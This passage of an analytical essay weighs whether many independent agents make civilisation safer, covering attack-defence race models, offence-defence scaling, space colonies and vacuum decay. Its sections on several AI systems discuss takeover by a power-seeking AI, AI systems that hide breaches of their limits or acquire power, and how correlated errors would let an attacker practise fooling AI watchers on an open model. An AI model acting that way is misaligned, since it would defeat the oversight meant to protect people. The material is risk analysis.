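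Restoring selection among cultures would require some of them to fail, and in the past cultures often failed through conquest or hunger. A world with thousands of strongly different cultures would probably also have a wider range of motives, so more people might be willing to use a world-destroying technology.

### Weapons that reach everyone or adapt

Distance protects a community only if the damage stops before it gets there. A hundred villages in one valley are no safer than one if a flood fills the whole valley. Soot from a large nuclear war could spread around the planet and reach countries far from the fighting, although some places would suffer much less than others. A weapon would have to travel farther to reach colonies in space, but the distance would not protect them from a weapon that could follow them there.

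When an attack reaches every community, diversity of vulnerability may still save some of them. A pathogen might not infect people with a certain immunity, for example. That protection fails if the attacker can adapt the weapon to each target. The figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes one attempt against each of five communities. If the attacker can make m independent attempts against each one, the chance that all k fall is

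(1 − (1 − q)^m)^k

If q stays at 0.1 and the attacker makes twenty attempts on each community, each has an 88 per cent chance of falling, and the chance that all five fall rises to about 52 per cent. With fifty attempts on each, it is about 97 per cent. Adding communities lowers this chance only slowly. Even a hundred communities, each facing fifty attempts, would all fall about 60 per cent of the time, unless the survivors learned from the early attacks or somebody stopped the attacker.

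## How rival agents detect and stop a destroyer

An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past most passive barriers eventually, so a civilisation also needs somebody to interrupt the attempts. In the second half of the maximum diversity defence, other agents do this. Some watch their rivals, some have reasons to intervene, and some have invented a protection such as a vaccine or software patch. They can save everyone only if they act in time.

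### A race between attack and defence

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, modelled such a race in a 2023 draft called *The Polarity Problem*. They wanted to know whether the first AI system to seek power for itself could permanently disable every later one and become a singleton, or whether several would survive. Their model has three main quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- the attack time A, which the first agent needs to plan and carry out an attack
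- the defence time D, which the second agent needs to build a defence
- the lag L, which is how far the second agent starts behind the first

The attacker wins if

A < L + D

The table uses the average values from two of their examples, read as days.

| Lag | Defence time | Defence ready | Attack ready | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | day 18 | day 30 | Defender |
| 60 | 3 | day 63 | day 6 | Attacker |

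When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each of the three times vary randomly around its average, the attacker's chance of winning was about 0.3 per cent in the first case and almost 100 per cent in the second. In the second case, the defender loses even though its defence takes half as long to build as the attack. Even if it could build the defence instantly, it would be 54 days late.

The inequality also applies to someone secretly preparing a world-destroying technology, if the lag is the time before anybody notices. It is a crude test, because in the model a finished defence is perfect and an agent without one is helpless.

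In a fuller version of the model, agents attack only if they expect to gain by it. A failed attack may bring retaliation or the loss of trade. Each additional rival also lowers an attacker's chance of beating them all. For example, an attacker with an independent 80 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 33 per cent chance of beating all five. An agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself instead of attacking.

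Trade and the threat of retaliation could restrain an agent that wants to rule the world, but people in the apocalyptic residual don't care about either, so somebody has to stop them physically. Having rivals can also give an agent a reason to attack, because the leading agent in the model worries that another will overtake it and strike first.

### Reciprocal accountability

Having many watchers can shorten the time it takes to detect an attack. Suppose one watcher has a 5 per cent chance per day of noticing an attacker's preparations, and so takes 20 days on average. Ten independent watchers would have a 40 per cent chance per day between them and take two and a half days on average. If the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 15, the alarm must come by day 15. On average, a single watcher would raise it five days too late, and ten would raise it more than 12 days early.

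The science fiction writer and physicist David Brin uses the term "reciprocal accountability" for arrangements in which powerful agents watch one another. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras all over their streets. Only the police can see the footage in the first city, while in the second everyone can, and citizens can also watch the police. Brin prefers the second city because people who watch others without being watched can abuse their power.

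David Brin thinks courts, markets and science rely on opponents having an incentive to find each other's mistakes. *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) proposes extending this principle to AI systems. They would be separate individuals that others could identify, with reasons to report one another's misbehaviour.

Courts and markets often correct a wrong only after somebody has suffered from it. Rival agents must stop someone with a world-destroying technology before it is used, so they have to notice the preparations, and one person working at home may leave few signs. Everyone benefits from successful monitoring, including those who didn't contribute, so each agent is tempted to leave the work to others.

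A watcher who finds a threat faces Szilard's dilemma, because explaining the danger may teach the method to more people. The unilateralist's curse also applies again, because any one watcher can act on a mistake. Suppose each of ten watchers has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a neighbour is about to destroy everyone. If any of them can launch a pre-emptive attack, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance per year that somebody starts an unnecessary war.

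Requiring two watchers to agree before anyone acts would cut that chance to about 0.4 per cent. It would lead to few additional missed attacks. If each watcher has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a real threat, at least two of the ten will notice it about 99 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the watchers judge independently, and waiting for a second opinion takes time that they may not have.

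### Defensive acceleration

A civilisation can also build its protections before anyone attacks. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme for this, which he called "d/acc". According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, the "d" stands for "defensive", and perhaps also for "decentralized" or "differential". ChainCatcher, another such site, says the programme aims to change the direction of technological progress rather than slow it down, by speeding up the technologies that make people safer and better able to withstand disasters.

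The d/acc programme is broad. The one-day meeting that ended with Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) covered computer security, defence against disease, physical resilience and public epistemics (how a society works out what is true), among other subjects. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a programme inspired by his essay. This shows that some investors are interested, but it doesn't show that defence can keep ahead of attack.

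Standing protection can work without anyone identifying the attacker. Clean air in a building, for example, prevents some infections no matter who released the germs or whether they meant to. Standing protection also makes the defender's lag much less important. In the case where the defender was 57 days too late, a suitable defence built the year before would have been ready on the first day.

Defenders have trouble knowing what to build. On the planet of magnesium sands, nobody would have prepared for a fire they couldn't imagine. Diversity of knowledge helps because inventors who worry about different things will prepare for different attacks.

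A protection that shields only one state's people could tempt that state to attack, because it would have less to fear from a war, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. A vaccine that everyone can get gives no state that advantage.

According to Unchained, Buterin also thinks that decentralisation discourages people from attacking each other. This is plausible for conquerors, since a decentralised society has no single centre to seize, but someone who wants to kill everybody doesn't need to seize one.

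Buterin returned to the subject in January 2025 with *d/acc: one year later*. According to ChainCatcher's summary (2025), the essay contrasts worlds where defence has the advantage with worlds where attack does, for example because creating viruses is easier than developing vaccines. ChainCatcher also reports that, for AI, he proposed legal liability for users, deployers and developers, and a worldwide "soft pause", built into hardware, that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

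Liability fits the idea of many agents checking one another, because it gives each agent a reason to be careful and lets those it harms sue. The pause fits less well, because it works only if it covers hardware almost everywhere, and that requires common control that rivals watching each other don't provide.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Whether defenders can keep up depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of stopping it. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence is cheaper. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that a technology's ratio can change when both sides increase their spending equally.

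One of their models is about software. A system has N hidden flaws, and each side searches for them at random. The attacker can use any flaw it finds, unless the defender has found it too and fixed it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the average number that only the attacker knows is

A × (N − D) / N

The table shows what happens with 100 flaws when both sides find equally many.

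| Flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker knows | Chance that the attacker knows at least one the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 10 | 9 | practically 100% |
| 50 | 25 | practically 100% |
| 90 | 9 | practically 100% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

At first, more effort helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Beyond 50, it helps the defender, who has fewer flaws left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. For example, suppose a border has ten crossing points, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has only enough troops to fill two points, the attacker can break through by concentrating on two while the defender covers all ten. If each side can fill five, the attack fails because the defender has half strength at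 every point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure success by the average, which suits conflicts where each breach does limited damage but is less reassuring if one breach could be fatal. The last column of the table stays at 99 per cent or more until the defender has found every flaw.

Adding defenders can leave an attacker with fewer usable flaws if the defenders search differently. Suppose the attacker finds 50 of the 100 flaws, and ten defending teams also find 50 each and share their results. If the teams search independently, the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that the attacker knows a flaw they all missed is about 5 per cent. If the teams think alike and find the same 50, the attacker still has 25 usable flaws on average, the same as against one team.

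If the attacker and the defenders use the same tools, they tend to find the same flaws, and the defenders can fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender benefits when the two sides' discoveries are more correlated. So defenders should differ from one another, but it helps if at least one of them thinks like the attacker.

More spending on both sides doesn't always eventually favour defence. It does in these models because complete protection at any point stops an attack there, and the defender can eventually protect every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor hits 80 per cent of the time, then on average 4 per cent of the missiles get through, which is 0.4 out of ten but 40 out of a thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever have enough interceptors to block every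 path, so they expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker.

The paper leaves attacks with pathogens to future work. This gap is important because a single release might spread to billions of people. More money would also achieve little against a method of attack that has no countermeasure.

The balance between attack and defence that is safest for states may not be the safest for humanity. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. But a war like that is no improvement if the attack kills everyone.

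### Several AI systems or one

AI systems could watch for destroyers, invent protections or be destroyers themselves, so people who study AI also disagree about whether diversity is safer. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a *PNAS Nexus* paper in which Hector Zenil and his co-authors argue for "agentic neurodivergence", an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values. None would dominate, and if one began to behave harmfully, others would counterbalance it.

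In the mathematical part of the paper, Zenil's team argue that an AI system powerful enough to count as generally intelligent will inevitably explore behaviour that nobody predicted, so nobody can guarantee that it will always do what people want. But the risk might still be very small, even if nobody can reduce it to zero. Nobody could guarantee that an ecosystem of AI systems would always do what people want either, so the result doesn't show that many systems are safer than one.

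The researchers also ran an experiment in which they told AI systems to play different roles, such as putting human welfare first, putting the environment first or having no particular values. They asked the systems ethically provocative questions and tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but also harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and produced a wider range of views.

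King's College London presents that range as a source of resilience, because the group is less likely to settle on one harmful opinion. But if others can easily talk a system out of a bad position, they may be able to talk it into one just as easily. The experiment also looked at what the systems said in a discussion. It did not test whether they would notice an attack, have the means to intervene and act quickly, all of which are needed to stop one.

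Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support having several systems for a different reason. If each powerful AI system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a lone system will probably be hostile to human interests, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. People might also survive as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. They concede that long wars between AI systems could kill human bystanders, but tentatively judge several systems safer than one.

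Critics reply by applying Bostrom's urn analogy to AI. Each extra AI project is another draw, and one bad draw could be enough to end humanity. The table shows how much the risk depends on whether one bad draw is enough, assuming that ten systems turn out safe or unsafe independently.

| Chance that each system is safe | Disaster with one system | Disaster with ten, if one unsafe system is enough to cause it | Disaster with ten, if one safe system is enough to prevent it |
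|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | practically 100% | 35% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | practically 0% |

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the offence-defence balance. Those who fear that each additional agent is another chance of a destroyer think the attacker has the advantage when the aim is extinction. Human beings die easily and nobody can bring them back, and a hostile AI system could threaten people's families to make them cooperate. Engineered pandemics may also be easier to start than to stop. If they are right, a safe system with a three-month lead might not be able to stop an unsafe one later.

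Defenders of having several AI projects answer that one responsible project could find a way to make AI systems safe and share it, or produce evidence of danger that persuades its competitors to be more careful. This seems more plausible while AI systems can't yet design a world-destroying technology. Once they can, a single unsafe system could do more harm than a responsible project could prevent by influencing others.

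Having several projects also gives thieves several targets. A thief might have a 50 per cent chance of stealing a powerful AI system from one central project. With three less attractive projects, and a one-in-three chance of theft from each, the chance of at least one theft would be about 70 per cent.

In the polarity model, a narrow capability gap between systems also helps the defender, because it means a short lag. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that several powerful systems are more likely than one, partly because the leading competitors are close together and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect more projects to narrow the gaps further, but they also point out that more projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking systems, or to find and disable them. They are therefore unsure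 whether adding projects would make people safer overall.

### Whether a balance would last

Even if several AI systems can check each other at first, competition may change the balance between them. Suppose some spend part of their resources on looking after people and others spend everything on growth. If the second kind starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows 10 per cent faster each year, it will have half of them after about 48 years. This can happen without anyone planning a takeover. A rule that every system must look after some people might not prevent it, because the most competitive systems would use as few resources as they could to comply.

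Supporters of plural AI hope to prevent this by starting with small communities. Each community would have an AI system with limited powers that serves only its members, and the communities would learn to settle disputes with one another before adopting more powerful systems. The largest players would enforce the limits on everyone else. Supporters point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Its deadlines pushed companies to develop substitutes that were not yet ready for large-scale use.

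Sceptics answer that those chemicals were far less valuable than AI, and that tolerable substitutes were within reach. They expect AI systems with fewer limits to earn more, and they think hiding a breach of those limits would be much easier than detecting one. They also think a capable system with limited powers would tend to acquire more, since influence is useful for almost any goal.

Both camps want a stable arrangement that stops the worst acts and otherwise leaves everyone free to differ. They disagree about whether communities can build it gradually as AI systems become more powerful, or whether somebody must first solve the technical problem of keeping very powerful systems safe. Nobody has tested either view on systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

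### Whether AI systems differ enough

Ten AI systems protect against a mistake by one of them only if the others don't make the same mistake. Having different makers doesn't ensure that, because companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed.

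In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. When they used one model to grade another's answers, it tended to favour models that resembled it. An AI watcher that resembles the planner might therefore approve a dangerous plan because both would miss the same flaw.

These tests measured answers and judgements, not attempts to stop an attack, and newer models may be more or less alike. Still, they are evidence against assuming that AI systems are independent because they come from different companies. Giving copies of one model different roles, as in the King's College London experiment, could give them different stated aims but not different knowledge, so a trick that fools one copy might fool them all.

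Shared errors are most useful to an attacker who knows about them. Someone looking for a way past ten AI watchers could practise on one that anybody can download, then try the successful attacks on the others. A defender would therefore need to test whether the watchers miss the same attacks before relying on them as a group.

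## Space settlement and methods that could destroy a galaxy

Spreading people across other stars would make it much harder to kill them all, but also much harder to monitor them, because even a message to the nearest star takes more than four years. Settling space could also give a civilisation far more independent agents than one planet can hold, and they would probably grow less alike over time in motives, knowledge and even biology. Both arguments about diversity therefore apply fully to such a civilisation.

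### Colonies as insurance

An asteroid impact or a nuclear war might ruin one planet, but people on other planets could survive and perhaps resettle it. *Security Among The Stars* assesses each risk separately and concludes that space settlement can make humanity significantly safer if people do it well. One condition is that colonies can support themselves, because a colony that depends on supplies from Earth may die even if the catastrophe doesn't reach it, just as New Zealand could run out of spare parts while it still had plenty of food. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, defines colonising space as creating self-sustaining colonies.

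The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, thinks this insurance has a large gap. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes his book *The Precipice*, where he writes that a few risks are "almost completely correlated" between planets. His examples are AI systems that don't share human aims and vacuum collapse, the change in the state of empty space that worried critics of particle colliders.

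*Space settlement and the time of perils* accepts this for vacuum collapse but doubts it for AI, designer diseases and computer viruses, because those need a recipient as well as a sender. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons and might refuse all contact. Others might isolate themselves to preserve humanity. Diversity of motives protects people here by leading some to cut themselves off, but isolation would not protect a colony from a weapon that can travel there on its own.

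### Whether colonies would attack one another

Torres, who compared the pacifist and psychopathic worlds, thinks space colonies would endanger each other. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) draws on international relations theory and the study of war to argue that a catastrophic conflict in space is likely enough to justify extreme caution. Torres wrote that people should regard "every second of delayed colonization" as immensely desirable. In a magazine article the same year, *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres concluded that in a colonised universe the probability of human annihilation "could actually rise rather than fall".

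Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them fear one another, and that this fear gives them a reason to strike first. Colonies light years apart would be in a similar position, because no central government could respond to an attack for years.

Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that this Hobbesian picture is "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He agrees with Torres that strategists should consider the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. But he sees a real danger that people will take the sceptics too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

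Fear leads to a first strike only when striking first looks safer than waiting. Between stars, striking first often wouldn't look safer, because an attacker would see its target's defences as they were years earlier and could not be sure of destroying every ship able to retaliate. For colonies that want to survive, this counts against Torres's forecast, but it wouldn't restrain the apocalyptic residual, who don't mind retaliation. A war that destroyed ten of a thousand colonies would still leave 990, so annihilation requires a method that reaches them all.

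### Stone's argument

In the online essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, looked for events that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. Stone accepts that settling other planets would protect humanity from eruptions, impacts and nuclear war, though almost none of these would leave the Earth less habitable than Mars. The table gives Stone's guesses for some of the candidate events.

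| Candidate | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

The self-replicating machines are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross had already suggested that one such probe, programmed to attack any planet with signs of technology, could empty a galaxy. An ordinary pandemic is not on the list because Stone expects a galactic population to be too biologically diverse for any single disease to infect everyone.

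The argument then runs much like Bostrom's, but with star systems in place of people. In a sequel in 2026, Stone names three features of the agents that would make a galaxy-wide catastrophe inevitable in the long run:

- They are powerful enough to cause one, on purpose or by accident.
- They are divergent, meaning that they act independently and can come to want different things.
- They are abundant and spread through space.

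Suppose there are 100 million independent systems, each with a one in a billion chance per century of triggering total destruction. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent per century, and about 50 per cent over seven centuries. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end vast suffering somewhere in the galaxy, but the arithmetic is the same for any motive.

All of this assumes that a method exists. In 2025 Stone thought it extremely likely that at least one threat on the list was real. The sequel gives a lower probability, between 20 and 70 per cent depending on the day, that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation. It also adds two candidates: faster-than-light travel and "memetic hazards", ideas so contagious and harmful that they could topple a civilisation.

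The chance that somebody uses such a method also cannot exceed that range, however many systems people settle. If the chance is 20 per cent, settlement would probably not doom the future in this way. Stone has said that "probably" in the essay's title means just over 50 per cent.

### Ord's 100 billion centuries

Stone's sequel quotes a comment that Ord posted under the original essay on 18 June 2025. Ord wrote that if people settled 100 billion star systems, the civilisation would face 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century, at least from dangers that nobody can defend against.

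Ord thinks humanity might reduce its risk to 1 per cent per century within a few centuries without great difficulty. For 100 billion systems together to be that safe, each would need a risk of about 1 in 10 trillion per century, and he is less sure that this is possible.

He considers this argument more robust than arguments about space wars, because it also covers accidents. He had long thought that humanity should bind its settlements to a common constitution forbidding attacks and the preparation of advanced weapons. But even settlements that obeyed it and shared the same values could each make a fatal mistake.

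The risk may depend on the number of independent governments rather than the number of people. Ord suspects that doubling the population of a well-governed star system would not double the chance that it triggers vacuum collapse, because its government can stop the most reckless citizen. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might well double the risk, since nobody has authority over the most reckless government.

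### Combining the two effects

Each new colony makes humanity less likely to die out through local disasters, but adds another agent that might destroy everything. Let q be the chance that a colony is lost to a local disaster in a given century, and u the chance that it triggers total destruction. As with separate communities on Earth, k colonies all suffer local disasters with probability q^k. If everything is independent, the chance that the civilisation survives the century is

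(1 − q^k) × (1 − u)^k

The table illustrates how the two effects combine. It uses invented inputs, with q = 0.1 and u = 1 in 10,000, so it is not a forecast.

| Colonies | Chance that local disasters destroy all | Chance that someone triggers total destruction | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 99.95% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1% | 99.0% |
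| 1,000 | practically zero | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 63% | 37% |

A civilisation is most likely to survive with four colonies. Adding more removes almost no further local risk but keeps increasing the risk of galaxy-wide destruction. A civilisation with a thousand colonies is hardly safer than one with a single colony.

The formula follows a model that Ord described in a second comment the same day. He set q at 10 per cent and u at one in a million, and found that the risk was lowest with about six planets. With a million planets, it was about 63 per cent per century. Making each colony a hundred times less likely to destroy everything therefore raises the safest number of planets only from four to six.

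Ord's model assumes that survivors rebuild the lost colonies before the next century. Even then, small risks accumulate. A group of four colonies with a 99.95 per cent chance of surviving each century has only about a 61 per cent chance of surviving a thousand centuries.

If local disasters were the only danger, slowly increasing the number of colonies could solve this problem. With q at 0.1, three colonies by the tenth century, five by the hundredth, seven by the thousandth and so on would be enough. The chance of losing them all in a given century would then fall so fast that the total risk over all time would stay below certainty. Adding colonies doesn't reduce the risk from dangers that strike every colony at once. Ord thinks indefinite survival requires people to cut the total risk by a constant fraction every century, which might mean making risk reduction a permanent priority.

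The formula also assumes that a method of total destruction exists. If there were only a 25 per cent chance of that, the probability of 10,000 colonies surviving the century would be about 84 per cent instead of 37 per cent, and it could not fall below 75 per cent however many colonies were added.

### How hard it would be to trigger vacuum decay

The 25 per cent figure comes from *Destroying the universe*, an essay on whether an advanced civilisation could deliberately make the vacuum decay. The essay estimates a chance of about 90 per cent that our vacuum is "metastable", and about 25 per cent that a civilisation could ever trigger its decay.

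A metastable vacuum withstands small disturbances but does not have the lowest possible energy. The essay compares it to a fizzy drink. The gas would be more stable outside the liquid, but a very small bubble redissolves because making its surface takes more energy than its volume releases. Only a bubble above a critical size grows. A large enough bubble of lower-energy vacuum would also grow, expanding at almost the speed of light and destroying everything it reached with almost no warning.

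The essay considers two ways our vacuum could be metastable. One involves the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. The other would come from a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't yet have.

| | Higgs field | Quantum gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Our vacuum is metastable in this way | 70% | 80% |
| If so, an advanced civilisation could trigger decay | about 15% | 20% |
| Both | about 10% | 16% |

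If the two are independent, the chance that at least one would work is about 24 per cent, which the essay rounds to 25.

The 70 per cent figure combines about a 90 per cent chance that the true values of quantities such as the top quark's mass imply a metastable vacuum, and about an 80 per cent chance that the relevant physics still holds at energies far beyond any experiment.

The 15 per cent figure combines the chances of two methods. The first is to create the critical bubble directly, which would take less than a kilojoule, about enough energy to lift 100 kilograms by a metre. But a very large number of particles would have to arrive in one precisely coordinated state, and every known way of making them would produce debris that ruins that state. The essay gives this method a 10 per cent chance.

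The second method would use tiny black holes to make the vacuum decay quickly. Physicists disagree about whether this would work, and the essay gives a 20 per cent chance that it would. It gives a 30 per cent chance that a civilisation could make such black holes, so this method adds about 6 per cent. An accelerator powerful enough to make them with existing techniques would be somewhat shorter than the radius of the Milky Way.

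The estimate for quantum gravity is much less certain. The essay gives the 20 per cent as its author's answer "if forced to guess", and the author knows of no detailed study of how anyone would trigger that kind of decay. Most of the headline figure therefore depends on a guess. Evidence from nature doesn't settle the matter either, because the cosmic rays that reassured the collider reviewers test only collisions between two particles. The direct method would need carefully arranged collisions of many particles, which have never occurred in nature.

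Stone's estimate of 50 per cent for vacuum decay rests on a broader assumption, that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. A reply under the original essay gave a counterexample: physicists can describe a black hole with a mass of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. The gap between 90 and 25 per cent in *Destroying the universe* reflects the same distinction between what could happen and what someone could cause.

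According to the essay, it is very unlikely that anyone could trigger decay with only the solar system's resources. The first few colonies would therefore add little risk of this kind. The danger would come later, when some of their descendants controlled whole galaxies.

### Removing one of the three features

Stone's sequel suggests that a civilisation could avoid the danger by making its agents less powerful, less divergent or less abundant.

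Settlers could agree to cap the number of stars anyone may own below the number needed for the easiest method of total destruction. A stronger enforcer could uphold the limit, or neighbours could act together against anyone who exceeded it. Alternatively, every system's infrastructure could include monitors that delete whatever is irrelevant and alert others to dangerous projects. Stone admits that an enforcer might become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself, and that a few systems could pool their stars to get round the limit.

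A limit on stars would also work only against methods that need a lot of resources. It might prevent anyone from building an accelerator the size of a galaxy, but it would do little to stop a harmful idea from spreading, or to stop someone from using a method that needed less than a kilojoule and only small equipment.

To limit divergence, people could send the same AI system to run every colony and update it from one centre. The colonies would then be much less independent, so each extra colony would add less risk. But as Stone recognises, this would create the risk of a common-cause failure, because one flaw at the centre could affect every colony.

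To limit abundance, humanity could send out machines that only gather energy and materials. Or people could flourish in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside. Ord suggests this too, along with utopias where settlers have too little technology to threaten the galaxy. Virtual worlds would be worth much less if David Pearce is right that digital minds can't be conscious. An outpost of machines would help humanity survive the loss of Earth only if it could recreate a population.

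Stone doesn't choose between these plans and expects any plan made now to be very bad, because so much of the relevant physics is unknown.

### Defending a star system

Lukas Finnveden, who also commented on Stone's essay, says he knows little about half the risks on its full list and thinks vacuum decay might still be a serious one. But his best guess is that defenders would have the advantage in space. To destroy something very distant, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny target, and the target can dodge by moving unpredictably. Suppose a space habitat is ten light years away. The attacker sees where it was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive. Moving at only one kilometre per second, the habitat could by then be more than 600 million kilometres from where the attacker saw it, about four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A planet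 would be an easier target because its orbit is predictable.

Finnveden also expects advanced civilisations to notice and destroy self-replicating machines before the machines become powerful enough to win. In 2025 Stone thought that attackers would eventually defeat any defence, which the essay called a minority view. By the sequel, Stone thought that physics probably favours the defender, though by an unknown margin. Stone still worries about machines released in uninhabited space, where they could multiply unseen.

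Another commenter, Sharmake, goes further in the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, arguing that once a civilisation has surrounded even one star with energy collectors, only a deep error in our present physics could leave it open to extinction. Sharmake therefore thinks a better title would say that interstellar travel poses "unacknowledged tail risks". The claim about physics seems too strong for vacuum decay, because the standard theory of particle physics predicts, on current best measurements, that our vacuum is metastable. We are safe because the decay would be hard to trigger, and no star system could defend itself once somebody had triggered it.

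### Outrunning the damage

Some colonists might escape a bubble of vacuum decay even if nobody can stop it. In the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a commenter called Jelle argued that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no single event could reach them all. A reply pointed out that speeds don't add this way. Two probes that each leave home at 70 per cent of the speed of light move apart at only 94 per cent of it, as measured from either one, so a signal from one can still reach the other.

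The expansion of the universe would eventually separate them permanently, but this would take about 20 billion years by that discussion's estimate. Until then, the survivors would be a thin outer shell of colonists who kept moving ahead of the destruction.

*Destroying the universe* models this shell. Suppose colonists spread at the speed of light, and any galaxy that triggers decay does so as soon as they settle it. With 1,000 such events across all the galaxies they can reach, about 1.2 per cent of the settled galaxies would survive, nearly all of them near the frontier. If the colonists are slower, the frontier stays ahead of the bubbles only if the delay between settlement and decay is long enough. Otherwise the bubbles catch up and almost nothing survives.

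Distance could therefore prevent extinction without preventing an existential catastrophe, because losing 98.8 per cent of settled galaxies would destroy most of the future's potential value.

### Whether advanced societies would agree

Stone thinks one of the best reasons for optimism is that advanced societies may converge in their values. They might discover the same moral truths, if there are any, or similar AI systems and incentives might lead them to similar conclusions. They would only need to agree not to do anything that could destroy the galaxy.

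Agreement of this kind would lower u in the formula for every colony at once. It wouldn't prevent the accidents that Ord worries about, and the colonies might agree on the wrong thing. Stone expects the most likely destroyer to want to end suffering. If the colonies all came to believe that ending suffering justifies destroying a galaxy, they would all become dangerous together. Some might at least try to stop the others if they disagreed.

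### If there are aliens

Humanity's values and laws would not bind an alien civilisation. Stone argues that if aliens exist, they will probably trigger a catastrophe sooner or later, and a bubble of vacuum decay might already be on its way here.

One commenter replied that aliens have had billions of years to do this but we are still here, so either they are absent, the dangers are exaggerated, or benign aliens protect our region. Stone answered that we could only find ourselves in a place that had survived, so our survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom had raised the same selection effect about colliders.

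Stone also thinks that aliens would make caution less attractive, because a civilisation that stayed small might have no influence over them. The formula supports this only in part. If 10,000 independent alien systems were each as likely as a human colony to destroy everything, four human colonies would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving the century, instead of 99.95 per cent. But the aliens would reduce the chance of survival by the same factor however many colonies humanity had, so four would still be the best number. More colonies would help only if they helped humanity restrain the aliens or bargain with them.

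## How many holders of power would be best

In the model of space colonies, the only benefit of extra colonies was insurance against local disasters. Extra people with power could also help because one of them might use that power unusually well. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) examines how many people should share power over the long-term future, weighing this benefit against the danger that one of them would destroy civilisation.

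Forethought is a research non-profit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. It worries that AI could let a small group seize power permanently, or concentrate wealth among people who already own capital. Fewer value systems would then shape the future. It therefore uses "moral diversity" to mean diversity of motives only among powerholders. It measures this diversity by counting powerholders, assuming that any two differ about as much as two living people picked at random.

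### Four types of powerholder

Forethought credits its main model to the philosopher Will MacAskill. The version with destroyers has four types of people:

- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings.
- Rivals also want vast resources, but for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
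- Easygoers want things that limited resources can provide, such as a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way.
- Destroyers would ruin most of the future's value if they could.

Suppose an auction divides up space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies but leave the distant ones cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals split those. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, equally wealthy on average, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

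B / (B + R)

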